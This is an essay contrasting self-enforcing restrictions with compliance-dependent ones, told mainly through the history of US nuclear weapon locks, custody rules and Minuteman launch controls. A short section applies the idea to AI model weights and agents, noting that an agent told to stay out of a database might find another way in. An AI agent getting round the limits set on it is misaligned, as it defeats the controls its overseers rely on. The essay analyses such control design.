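# Self-enforcing and compliance-dependent restrictions, from nuclear weapon locks to AI

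## Locks that hold by themselves and rules that someone must obey

A town that wants to keep cars out of a street can put up a no-entry sign or set a steel bollard in the road. Most drivers obey the sign, so on most days the two work about equally well. But a driver who decides to go through anyway can pass the sign and perhaps pay a fine later, while the bollard will stop his car.

The custodian is whoever has physical possession or day-to-day control of the restricted thing, whether a person, a military unit, a state or a company. A self-enforcing restriction, like the bollard, stops even a custodian who wants to break the rule. A compliance-dependent restriction, like the sign, is one the custodian could break at once, and only orders, a contract, loyalty or fear of consequences prevent that.

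The difference matters for nuclear weapons because the unit that guards a warhead is also well placed to misuse it. Governments have had to decide how far to trust the unit and how far to build weapons that do not require that trust. Developers and users of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice. A limit on what an AI system may do can be set by a contract, by an instruction to the system, by its training, or by a barrier that the user cannot get past.

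### The test

Whether a restriction enforces itself depends on what a custodian would still need if he had the restricted item and wanted to break the rule. If he would need nothing more, the restriction depends on his compliance. If he would still need a code, a part, a skill or enough undisturbed time, the restriction enforces itself against him for as long as he lacks it. Reluctance doesn't count as a barrier, because the test assumes he wants to break the rule. Fences and sentries outside don't count either, because he is already past them and may well be a sentry himself.

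Whether a restriction is self-enforcing depends on the person, the act and the period of time. In *Code v2*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2006) imagines a car radio that a security code ties to one car, so that it stops working if someone removes it. This restriction is self-enforcing against a thief, who cannot make the stolen radio play. But if a leasing contract forbids moving the radio to another car and the driver knows the code, he can move it that afternoon, so for him the restriction depends on compliance. The code also does not stop the thief from carrying the radio off or smashing it, just as a lock that blocks a nuclear detonation does not stop anyone from driving away with the weapon.

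A padlock that takes ten minutes to saw through is self-enforcing for ten minutes, which helps only if guards can arrive in that time. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* lists delay as one of five functions of nuclear security (the others are to deter, detect, deny and defeat). Delay gives security forces more time to engage an intruder. If a government has taken over the whole storage site and no relief force is coming, the same lock has to withstand months of work.

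The number of people who make up the custodian also has to stay fixed. The two-person rule, a rule or mechanism that prevents anyone from reaching or using a critical item alone, may stop one disloyal officer but not two who work together.

### What to ask of each case

A bicycle chain and a bank vault are both self-enforcing, so a useful description of such a restriction includes the time, skill and money needed to remove it without the code, and the risk of failure. That risk matters because some protective systems ruin what they protect. The Department of Defense describes an active protection system, present on some US weapons, that automatically damages or destroys critical components when it senses unauthorized access. A custodian who triggers it in a failed attempt is left with a damaged weapon.

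Public evidence on how hard nuclear weapon locks are to defeat is deliberately limited. In *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the Department of Energy requires its research staff to protect information about new control measures as classified or otherwise restricted. Outsiders can seldom establish how long a lock would hold against a determined owner, though they can often establish that it exists.

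The code holder is whoever has the secret or approval that lifts the restriction. If the custodian is also the code holder, the lock is only a rule for that person, however well made it is. If they are different people, most of the protection comes from how hard it is for the custodian to get the code or bypass the lock. A nuclear weapon's enabling code, which makes the weapon able to work, is easily confused with an authorization, which is the order that makes its use lawful. A crew might have a valid order but no code, or everything it needs to fire but no order. Only the lack of a code would hinder a crew willing to fire without an order.

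The last question is whose willingness the restriction still needs. A lock blocks an act whether or not the custodian is willing to refrain from it, but people still have to fit the lock and keep it working, and the code holder has to keep the code secret. US officials worry about this dependence. The Department of Energy requires checks that nobody has altered the control devices in the stockpile, measures to stop anyone from degrading them, and safeguards against suppliers' components with hidden content that could override them. People get unescorted access near a weapon only under a reliability programme. By the Department of Defense's account, screening for the programme includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel records and an interview, and evaluation continues once the person is in the job. These protections themselves depend on people's compliance.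 It is hard to think of any restriction that needs nobody's willingness, but restrictions differ in how many people they depend on and how far those people are from the thing being restricted.

### Custody, always/never and use control

The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, designs, builds and dismantles U.S. nuclear weapons, and the military has custody of them for most of their lives. The Department of Defense defines custody as "the responsibility for controlling the transfer, movement, and access" to a weapon or its components. Only the President can authorize the use of a nuclear weapon. Thousands of people can therefore help handle the weapons without having the authority to decide to fire them.

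Insiders call the resulting demand "always/never" because a nuclear weapon must always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise. These requirements can conflict, since a lock that would stop a thief can also stop a crew with a lawful order if the code comes late or the device fails. The Department of Energy's order requires protection against both kinds of failure, which the department calls "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use".

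Use control is the official US name for the measures that try to satisfy both halves. The Department of Defense's public overview of the arsenal, the *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* (2020), describes itself as unofficial and refers readers to statutes, directives and orders for definitive guidance, so those are better sources for a definition. The department's manual chapter *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) covers positive measures that "allow the authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use". The Department of Energy's nearly identical definition of *Use Control* refers to "systems, devices, or procedures" that allow timely authorized use while preventing or delaying an unauthorized detonation.

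The word "delay" in these definitions indicates that some of the measures only slow unauthorized use. The word "procedures" means that use control includes compliance-dependent measures as well as self-enforcing ones, so knowing that a weapon has use control does not settle whether its restrictions enforce themselves. The 1996 manual lists the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code, under the same heading as the practice of removing critical components and storing them separately until an authorizing message arrives. Separate storage stops a person who has the weapon but cannot reach the store. If a unit holds the keys to both buildings, the restriction depends on the unit obeying orders. The Department of Defense also notes that not every weapon has every device.

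Current orders keep the mixture. *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026), a Department of Energy order from August 2026, calls for combining controls, such as physical security and access controls, with design features. (The 2026 orders call the Department of Defense the Department of War.) An earlier Department of Energy order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), comes closest in official language to the idea of a self-enforcing restriction. It directed research toward delaying or denying an adversary with a capability that "either is inherent in the design or does not require human intervention". The research section of the order that replaced it in 2026 omits that sentence, though this may only be tidier drafting, since the new section still asks for technologies that strengthen security and use control.

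Even hardware restrictions differ in whether they depend on a person to act. The active protection system makes a warhead inoperable without anyone's help. The command disablement system does the same only if a person decides to trigger it, so it cannot stop a custodian who is alone with the weapon and chooses not to disable it.

### Model weights, running, retraining and agents

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on numbers, often many billions of them, called model weights. During training, a computer works through an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the weights a little at a time so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. The result is a file, and anyone who has it can copy it or, with suitable hardware, run it.

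Running a model means using its weights to compute an output from an input, such as a question, without changing the weights. Retraining means adjusting the weights again with new examples, which changes the model's behaviour. This usually takes a small fraction of the computing used in the original training.

Who can do these things depends on where the file is. Many developers keep their weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. These customers never hold the file, so they can run the model only while the developer keeps processing their requests, and can retrain it only if the developer sells that as a service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and retrain, so everyone who downloads the file becomes a custodian.

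An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools attached. The model outputs a step, such as a web search, a computer command or an email, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. What an agent can do therefore depends as much on its accounts, passwords and permissions as on its weights. Instructing an agent to stay out of a database works like the no-entry sign, while withholding the database password is closer to the bollard, at least until the agent finds another way in. Applying the test to an agent means supposing that its next steps lead towards the forbidden act and asking what would block them. This requires no view on whether software can want things.

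### Neighbouring distinctions

Economists use the term "self-enforcing" in a different sense. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, Telser (1980) defines a self-enforcing agreement as one in which each party decides alone whether to continue. A party quits only when it would gain more by quitting now than it expects to earn by continuing, with future earnings discounted to today's value. Telser (1987), in a later chapter with the same title, adds that a party who discovers a violation can do nothing about it except end the agreement. No court or other third party rules on the matter.

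Suppose a supplier earns a profit *v* from a steady customer at the end of every year, expects to do so indefinitely, and discounts future money at a yearly rate *r*. Continuing is then worth *v/r*, and the supplier cheats only if the one-time gain *G* from cheating exceeds that amount. If *v* is $10,000 and *r* is 10 percent, continuing is worth $100,000, so the supplier passes up a chance to gain $60,000 by cheating but takes a chance to gain $150,000.

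By the custodian test, Telser's agreement is entirely compliance-dependent. The supplier has everything he needs to break it today, but he keeps it because honesty is more profitable. The agreement resembles a bollard only in that neither needs outside enforcement. A better offer can end the agreement overnight. Such an offer may also persuade someone to spend more on opening a lock, but it doesn't make the lock any easier to open.

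Safety is another closely related concept. Safety usually concerns accidents, while security concerns intentional acts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes*, describes nuclear security in terms of "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts". American usage is looser, and the Department of Defense counts unauthorized actions under weapon safety, along with errors and acts of nature. Its numerical safety requirements, however, concern physical conditions. In normal conditions, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. Before the weapon receives the enabling signals, the limit is one in a million for each credible accident or exposure to abnormal conditions, such as a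 fire or a crash.

Engineers can estimate figures like these for lightning and burning fuel, but they can hardly do so for a custodian who looks for a weak point, fails, and tries somewhere else. A hinged cover over a switch is a good safety device because it prevents accidental presses, but it doesn't stop anyone who means to press the switch. The test for self-enforcement is only whether a restriction stops someone who is deliberately trying to get past it.

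Self-enforcing restrictions all work by prevention, but so do many restrictions that depend on somebody's compliance. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, uses a wall to distinguish prevention from the threat of punishment: "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on". A guard who grabs an intruder's arm also prevents the act, but he would not do so if he had taken a bribe.

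The threat of punishment often influences people before any punishment is imposed. Lessig distinguishes the moment when a sanction is imposed from the moment when a person feels it. He says he now refrains from cheating on his taxes because he accepts the tax law, and no longer because he fears jail. A compliance-dependent restriction can hold for decades on that basis. It is still compliance-dependent because it would fail if its custodian decided to stop complying, however likely or unlikely that is.

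The closest parallel to this distinction is Lessig's contrast between law and architecture. In his scheme, law, social norms, markets and architecture constrain behaviour. By architecture he means the physical world as people find it or build it, and software is its online counterpart. Lessig calls architecture "self-executing". A lock works without the police, prosecutors and courts that laws need to have an effect. It even stops a thief who does not know it is there, whereas a law does not constrain people who have never heard of it.

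The two classifications still differ in places. Lessig counts speed bumps as architecture, but a driver who does not care about his suspension can take one at full speed. By the custodian test, he lacks nothing he needs to speed, and the bump only penalizes him for it. In Lessig's classification, a locked front door is architecture for everyone, including the householder with the key, whom it does not restrict. Lessig sorts constraints by how they work, while the custodian test sorts them by what remains out of a particular person's reach, so the test can classify the same door differently for different people.

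Software fits the comparison with walls even less well. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, accepts that a program, like a wall, acts automatically and before the fact. He argues that software is still a separate category, because programmers can write almost any rule they can describe precisely, and because programs fail suddenly. A program, unlike a highway, can be hacked, and changing a single bit can completely break one that was fully working. This complicates the question of how much effort it takes to defeat a restriction. Pulling out one bollard doesn't loosen the next, but a method that defeats one copy of a program will usually defeat every identical copy with almost no further effort.

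Lessig's nuclear example concerns the "always" half of always/never. In the original design, as Lessig tells it, missile silo crews would be ordered to launch and would face a court-martial if they refused. Tests showed that the military could not fully rely on them, since each crew member had to judge whether to obey. Wiring every missile to one button on the President's desk would have solved that problem, but it would also have removed the crews' judgment as a check on the decision to launch, and Lessig allows that the check may be worth having. On this account, depending on the crews' willingness makes a rogue launch possible but might also stop a launch that a President should never have ordered.

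## American nuclear weapons in Europe: from a sentry to a coded lock

By the late 1950s the United States kept nuclear bombs on the air bases of its allies in Western Europe, some of them mounted on allied aircraft. These allies belonged to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), formed in 1949 to defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. They supplied aircraft, missiles and crews, and the United States supplied the bombs and warheads. American law did not let the government hand the weapons over in peacetime, so US soldiers stayed with them.

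Squadrons kept some aircraft, normally four each, on "quick reaction alert" because a surprise attack might destroy the aircraft before anyone could load them. Each alert aircraft had a bomb attached and a target assigned, and could take off within about five minutes of an alarm. These bombs were harder to control than bombs in a guarded bunker.

### One sentry on the runway

In November and December 1960, five members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear energy, went to see how this worked, along with staff and weapons scientists. The committee later told the White House that the group had visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). One of the group's consultants was Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that had designed the first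 atomic bombs.

Agnew described the alert aircraft in a 2005 interview with the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project. He had asked the American on guard, a soldier of eighteen or nineteen with a rifle, what he was supposed to do. The soldier said he was guarding the weapon. Agnew asked what he would do if the four pilots came out and got into their aircraft, and whether he was going to shoot something. Agnew thought the arrangement was obviously ridiculous.

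The story has several versions, all with an aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon, a foreign pilot and one young American sentry. The physicist Richard Garwin (2015), in *Harold M. Agnew*, puts the sentry at the end of a runway in Germany, where his job is to shoot to stop any aircraft from taking off with an American nuclear weapon. In another version, the sentry says he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb.

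By the custodian test, the pilot and his squadron were the custodians, regardless of who had custody on paper. The pilot had a working bomb and an aircraft ready to fly, and he needed nothing else. The sentry was an external barrier who might have stopped one aircraft if he had fired in time. Otherwise, the bomb stayed on the ground because the pilot was loyal, his commanders did not order him to take off, and the host government kept its promises to NATO.

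Chet Holifield, the congressman who led the group, sent its findings to President John F. Kennedy on 15 February 1961, less than four weeks after Kennedy took office. In his covering letter he called the custody system "fictional" and warned of unauthorized use and accidental detonation. He also complained that the Department of Defense had not given the committee the legally required information about these arrangements.

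Holifield was blunter in September 1962, when the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) met in closed session with General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the US armed services). He said the United States had "technical custody" of the weapons, but for all practical purposes had turned them over to friendly nations and kept only a "token custody". The Atomic Energy Act referred to possession and transfer, not custody, and in Holifield's opinion the allies already had actual possession in some cases, most clearly with the alert aircraft. Senator Wallace Bennett, who had also been on the trip, worried that local pressures would soften the arrangement until there was "nothing much left but a paper".

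The inspectors were worried about more than a rogue pilot. Holifield spoke of unstable governments, Communist infiltration and sabotage, and "a Colonel's Revolt" in which a unit might seize the weapons. A measure that stops one of these threats may be useless against another. A second guard would have helped against a single pilot, but not against a government that had decided to seize the bombs stationed on its soil.

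### A number held somewhere else

During the trip Agnew suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands. When he got home he wrote a long report, which the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, forwarded with a covering letter. Fred Iklé and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had already called for a code-operated lock in 1958, but according to Garwin, Agnew didn't learn of their report until 2012.

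Agnew took his proposal to Donald Cotter, an engineer at Sandia, the Albuquerque laboratory that developed the non-nuclear parts of the weapons. Cotter had managed the development of the type of bomb that had alarmed Agnew in Europe. The two built a demonstration model to show the committee, but it didn't work. In rehearsal, a green light kept coming on when Agnew's script called for a red one, so they reversed the order of the demonstration. Cotter operated the device first, and Agnew then told the committee that whichever light had appeared was the right one. "Didn't work but we didn't tell them," he recalled. The committee backed the idea before it had seen a reliable device.

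In a document that is now partly declassified, US officials later called PALs "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" over the use of nuclear weapons. Once installed, a PAL makes enabling the weapon, or in some cases getting access to it, "dependent upon code possession".

Before the lock was added, orders, guards and agreements limited what the pilot was allowed to do with a working bomb. Afterward, he could still ignore all of them and fly to a target, but the bomb would not work unless he found the code or defeated the lock. Being willing to break the rules would not help him do either. For the pilot, the restriction had changed from compliance-dependent to self-enforcing.

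The coded lock supplemented the older controls, which stayed in place. Under the Department of Defense's 1996 manual, senior NATO commanders tell the allied unit that it has a mission, while US commanders separately tell the American custodial unit that it may release the weapon. The Americans hand the weapon over only when a valid order has arrived through both channels. This procedure depends on the custodial unit obeying orders and keeping hold of the weapon, and the lock covers the case in which the unit fails to do either one.

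Agnew was still worried about unauthorized use in 2005, when he recalled meeting a Pakistani brigadier who assured him that Pakistan had good control because it kept its warheads apart from its missiles. Agnew thought this was bad because, although separation makes a hasty launch harder, someone could still put a warhead in a pickup truck. He wanted a device that would prevent people with physical access to a warhead from using it.

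### "What if we don't get the code?"

The American military was, in Agnew's words, "tremendously opposed", for two reasons. Officers felt insulted by the lock because they took it as a sign that Washington did not trust them. They also asked what would happen if the code never came. Agnew answered that they were not supposed to go without it, and that waiting for a code was no different from waiting for somebody to say "go".

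That reply is good for a crew that can act only on orders and has a working radio. It is weaker once an attack has destroyed the headquarters that would send the number. Lemnitzer told the committee that communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous", and that he did not want American forces to have weapons "only to find them inoperative because of destruction of a headquarters". He said a device hurried into service could in effect disarm the United States. The inspectors themselves had found some evidence to support him. At one base, the link to NATO's commander in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines.

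This is the always/never conflict in practice. The Joint Chiefs said that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness," and they considered the weapons in Europe adequately safe, given what the forces there had to be ready to do. Half a century later, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) described the same trade-off to the Senate. If a President gives lower commanders advance authority to fire, an enemy gains less by striking the leadership first, but the risk grows that someone will use a weapon without authorization or in confusion. A lock reduces that risk but increases what an enemy gains by striking the leadership, and these effects are strongest in a war that has cut communications with the code holder.

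But Air Force general John D. Stevenson, whom Agnew described as "a tactical guy", pointed out that without the device he had to keep his weapons under lock and key in a few places. With it, he would be free to disperse them among many bases, where a single attack could not destroy them all, and he wouldn't have to worry about somebody using them. This argument did much to persuade the services to accept the device.

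A new name also helped. Garwin remembers the device as the "preventive action link", and Holifield was still calling it the "Prescribed Action Link" in 1962, but the name that lasted was "permissive action link". Garwin gives the name change much of the credit for overcoming military concern. He may overstate its effect, since Stevenson's argument offered commanders something they wanted.

Stevenson's argument has a drawback that he did not dwell on, at least as Agnew retold it. If commanders respond to a lock by spreading weapons over more bases, with fewer guards at each, more people get the chance to steal a weapon or tamper with it. This offsets some of the safety that the lock provides. Whether the result is safer overall depends on how long the lock can withstand tampering, which was still a concern in 1962.

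### Kennedy's order

Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to the allies while they looked for a solution. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the halt lasted until plans to install PALs were under way. Kennedy also wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law". By 1 May 1962 he had decided to resume the shipments, and officials explained the decision to senior committee members that day (*White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, 1962).

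Five weeks later, on 6 June, Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), usually called NSAM 160. It committed the government to buying "appropriate devices" for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces. An attached memo by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, is the clearest surviving statement of what the first locks were for.

Wiesner listed four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

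1. Stop a lone "psychotic" from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make sure that an organized group or a foreign power could not use a weapon it had seized by force.

Wiesner wrote that existing measures already met the first aim at least in part, and that the new equipment would give "probably decisive" protection there. He was confident that it would "deter", a weaker word than "prevent", unauthorized use by units holding the weapons in a crisis. The fourth aim could not yet be met, because it required further development to produce weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

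His list fits the custodian test closely. The aims differ mainly in how many people the custodian includes and how long they have the weapon to themselves. The same device can be nearly certain to work against a disturbed individual but may not work against a state.

Wiesner gave the President five programmes to choose from, with estimates from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then built the weapons.

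| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Estimated completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Warheads for Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
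| IV | As III, plus weapons for US forces committed to NATO, except on US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | As IV, plus US systems based in Britain and attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth programme. Garwin, who helped Wiesner push the project through the White House, recalls that they worked out the full price only later. It was $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons, or $140 million, six times the estimate in Wiesner's memo. Even this programme included no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon for infantry that might be deployed far forward.

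The decision about who would hold the combinations was left for later, and it was arguably the more important one. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold them. If necessary, the American custodial officer on the base could have the combination, and the weapons would then be as ready as before. Wiesner meant this as reassurance about readiness, but it would give up much of the lock's effect, because the same officer would have both custody of the weapons and the combination. An allied pilot would still need the combination, but he could try to persuade or threaten the officer on his own base to get it.

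Other officials noticed the problem. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, listed what the project's planners needed to know, including "the point in the chain of command" that would hold the code. One partial remedy was to give each of two custodians only half of the code, so that the lock itself enforced the two-person rule.

In 1987, Cotter described a compromise in which enough places would have the codes for forces that survived an attack to use their weapons, but not so many that control would suffer. By published accounts, the codes were distributed fairly widely, but not to the commanders of individual weapons. A code holder can also make a lock ineffective without altering it, as the Air Force reportedly did when it set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros.

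Kennedy chose a broader policy than the committee that had prompted it wanted. By September 1962 Holifield was complaining to Lemnitzer that the policy covered weapons "on our own ships" and entirely in American hands. He thought locks on those weapons would cause delay and bring no benefit. He and his colleagues had wanted to use the locks selectively, to keep weapons on foreign soil under American control. White House, State and Defense officials argued for uniform treatment, partly to avoid telling some allies that Washington trusted them less than others.

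Kennedy had the better case on this point, at least if the purpose was to stop unauthorized use by anyone. Wiesner's third aim referred to "our own or allied military forces". Holifield's position assumed that only the custodian's nationality mattered, and that American crews could be trusted to obey. The officers who felt insulted by the lock had asked Washington to make the same assumption.

### What it would take to defeat one

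Officials have never published how much time or skill it takes to defeat a PAL. The only public information is a few statements by people who knew or studied the programme, and these do not all agree.

Weapons designers recognized that a person with access and some time could get past the earliest locks fairly easily, and they set out to make later ones much harder to reach. The first coded switches took a four-digit number, later ones took six digits, and the most recent take twelve. Garwin adds that after too many wrong numbers the weapon would lock permanently, and the factory would have to rebuild it. The limit on wrong guesses matters more than the length of the code. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief allowed ten guesses, for example, would have one chance in 100,000.

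The strongest claims are about a later generation of locks, which Stein and Feaver (1987), in *Assuring control of nuclear weapons*, trace to work at Livermore, the second American weapons design laboratory. In 1961 scientists there gave up on an indestructible lock and tried instead to make a weapon that would become unusable if anyone tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that the approach worked. This is close to what Wiesner had said was missing in 1962. Stein and Feaver write that an attempt to bypass one of these later locks leaves the weapon inoperative until the factory reassembles it.

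They also reported the belief that even an expert thief with the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical capability of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. If that is right, the device meets Wiesner's fourth aim, and the restriction is self-enforcing even against a state. Feaver similarly told the Senate in 2017 that PALs "rendered the weapon inert" for a thief or an unauthorized user. An unnamed weapons designer compared bypassing a PAL to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

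Admiral Gerald Miller was more careful when he testified in March 1976, at hearings published as the House Committee on International Relations' *First use of nuclear weapons* (1976), that the PAL programme had been developed "to reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation". The Department of Defense was also careful twenty years later. Its general phrase for use control was "prevent or delay", but the 1996 manual describes the coded inputs of PALs only as a way to "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts.

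Even two of the lock's inventors seem to have disagreed about whether it could be bypassed. In 1987 Cotter hinted that the newest generation could not be bypassed. Agnew said in 2005 that however clever the devices were, people who "really have access and can fool around with them long enough" could bypass them. He thought the lock only stopped someone from grabbing a weapon and using it straight away.

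Some of this disagreement arises because the statements refer to different devices at different dates. Miller was describing a whole family of devices, which in 1976 included simple ones, and an official definition has to be true of the weakest device it covers. Stein and Feaver made their strong claim only about the latest designs. Agnew's remark has no such limit, and it came eighteen years after their book. But he had long been away from the weapons programme by then, so he may have been making a general point about locks rather than judging the current ones.

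Outsiders cannot determine how hard the locks are to bypass. Miller repeatedly declined to give the congressmen more detail because the subject was "highly classified", and Stein and Feaver could report what insiders believed but could not test it. Officials also have reasons to overstate or understate the locks' strength, since a reputation for unbeatable locks discourages thieves and a modest description commits officials to nothing. The safest reading of the public record is that the locks would stop anyone with little time to bypass them, which is enough on an airfield that American troops could soon recapture.

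### Twenty years of installation

Installing the locks on the weapons took far longer than Wiesner's estimate of August 1964. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, four months after NSAM 160, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no locks. According to accounts of the crisis, the Joint Chiefs, on Kennedy's instructions, ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles if someone tried to launch them without the President's permission. Kennedy was relying on the commander to obey and to act in time, much as the base in Germany had relied on the sentry.

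In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the project the government's highest priority, but the schedule still slipped. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964), sent a month before Wiesner's original completion date, came with a revised installation plan that ran into 1966.

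Eight years later, in 1974, many weapons still had no PAL. That year two NATO members came into armed conflict, almost certainly Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. According to the Department of Defense's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, Greece pulled its military out of the alliance in anger at Washington's failure to make Turkey withdraw. According to Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned during the conflict that many tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind meant for the battlefield, had no PALs, and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted those weapons.

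Holifield's group had described this danger in 1960, when it warned that governments and officers on allied soil might want American bombs for their own purposes. Nobody is known to have tried to seize one. Where the bombs had no locks, this was because people on the bases followed the rules or because American guards stood in the way. The worry lasted into the next year, when Congress cut off military aid to Turkey and the Turks began closing American bases. According to the National Security Archive, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs described Turkish compliance at a White House meeting in mid-1975, observing that the Turks had been behaving "responsibly".

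The remaining tactical weapons received PALs over the next two years, but that count evidently included plain combination locks. Wiesner had proposed those in 1962 only as a stopgap for bombs that could not easily take the coded switch. Stein and Feaver found that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks in 1981, two decades after Agnew questioned the sentry, and that some of these locks were still in service when their book appeared in 1987. Many of the other weapons had early versions of the coded switch, so fewer than half of the weapons in Europe in 1981 had the kind that a national laboratory supposedly could not bypass.

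## Minuteman missiles: two keys, an unlock code and the people above them

The Minuteman is a nuclear missile that can reach a target on the other side of the world in about half an hour. The Air Force put the first ones on alert in late 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and built the force up to 1,000. They stood in silos on American soil, out of reach of foreign pilots and host governments. American officers had custody of them, and Holifield thought the country could trust those officers without a lock.

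Two officers at a time controlled ten missiles from an underground launch control centre behind an eight-ton door. *Minuteman Missile*, the National Park Service's history of the missile field in South Dakota, quotes a 1963 magazine article that said the Air Force needed officers it could count on to fire in a nuclear war, "and not before".

### Two officers and two keys

The launch keys lay in a red metal box, and at the start of a shift each officer put his own padlock on it. *'Peace Through Deterrence' in Underground Bunkers* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that each officer had a separate secret combination, so the box opened only if both took part. The switches for the keys were 12 feet apart, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, and the officers had to turn both keys at once.

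An officer who wanted to launch on his own was in the room with the keys, but he still needed his partner's combination and a second pair of hands. The arrangement was therefore self-enforcing against a lone officer as long as his partner refused to help, but it depended on compliance to stop two officers who agreed to launch.

In addition to the pair's "vote", a launch takes a second one from another launch control centre or an airborne command post. "One crew can't launch by themselves," an Air Force major says in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an article from a missile wing's public affairs office. That is a little too strong, because the two-vote rule has exceptions, according to a letter by Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who became a prominent critic of the system. Arms Control Wonk published the letter in 2008 as *Blair on The Ever-Ready Nuclear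 Missileer*. Other crews can also send a code to inhibit an erroneous launch, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

Ten officers control a squadron of fifty missiles. Blair, Philippe and Weiner point out in *Right of Launch* (2020) that two votes, each from a two-officer crew in a different launch centre, are enough to launch. Four officers could therefore satisfy the two-person rule. It would surely be very hard to get four officers to agree to start a nuclear war, but the second centre is a check on the first only if its crew is willing to act as one. Crews in different centres did cooperate in smaller breaches. The National Park Service tells of an officer who wanted to listen to a football game on the system that carried headquarters' surprise radio checks. A colleague in another centre agreed to answer the check in his name and telephone him with any news.

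Many two-person rules have no hardware to enforce them. The Department of Defense calls its two-person rule the most important part of "procedural security" for nuclear weapons. The rule requires at least two screened people who know the task to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon, and each must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorized act. But detecting an act does not stop it, and if one of the two looks away or falls asleep, the other has everything needed to act alone.

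In July 2008, three missile officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota fell asleep while they should have been watching a container of launch codes. The Air Force concluded that the codes had stayed secure in locked containers whose combinations only the crew knew, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The locks worked whether or not the officers were awake. The Air Force removed the three from missile duty, docked their pay for two months and disciplined six other officers, according to the magazine's *ICBM Crew Punished*. Those penalties may help keep future crews awake, but they came too late to protect the codes that night.

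Screening selects officers by what they are willing to do. According to Wiese, the reliability programme excludes both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. It may do more than the padlocks to prevent a rogue launch, because it keeps most people who would attempt one out of the capsule. But it does not limit what an officer can do if he passes the screening and later changes his mind.

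### Eight zeros

The keys could not stop two crews who agreed to launch. The Minuteman's unlock code, called the enabling code, was supposed to stop them, because the missiles would not accept a launch command until the crew entered a number that crews did not have until higher headquarters sent it. But if Blair is right, every crew knew the number for about fifteen years.

In January 2004 Blair asked Robert McNamara, Defense Secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, about these locks. McNamara said he had personally seen to their installation and considered them essential to preventing an unauthorized launch. Blair then told him that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, had installed the locks but quietly set them all to zeros. McNamara replied, "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" (Blair, 2004, *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear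 Dark*). Blair writes that the command worried more about a code delaying a wartime launch than about an unauthorized launch. In his time, crews used a launch checklist that required them to make sure nobody had accidentally dialled in any digit other than zero.

The story spread widely only in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee then asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

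Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. The technical manual in force in 1973 gives eight zeros as the normal setting of the panel, and its launch checklist has no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual includes that step. The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, now declassified, describes a modification "removing the launch enable code" from the launch control centre. From then on, a crew would receive the code only as part of a launch order.

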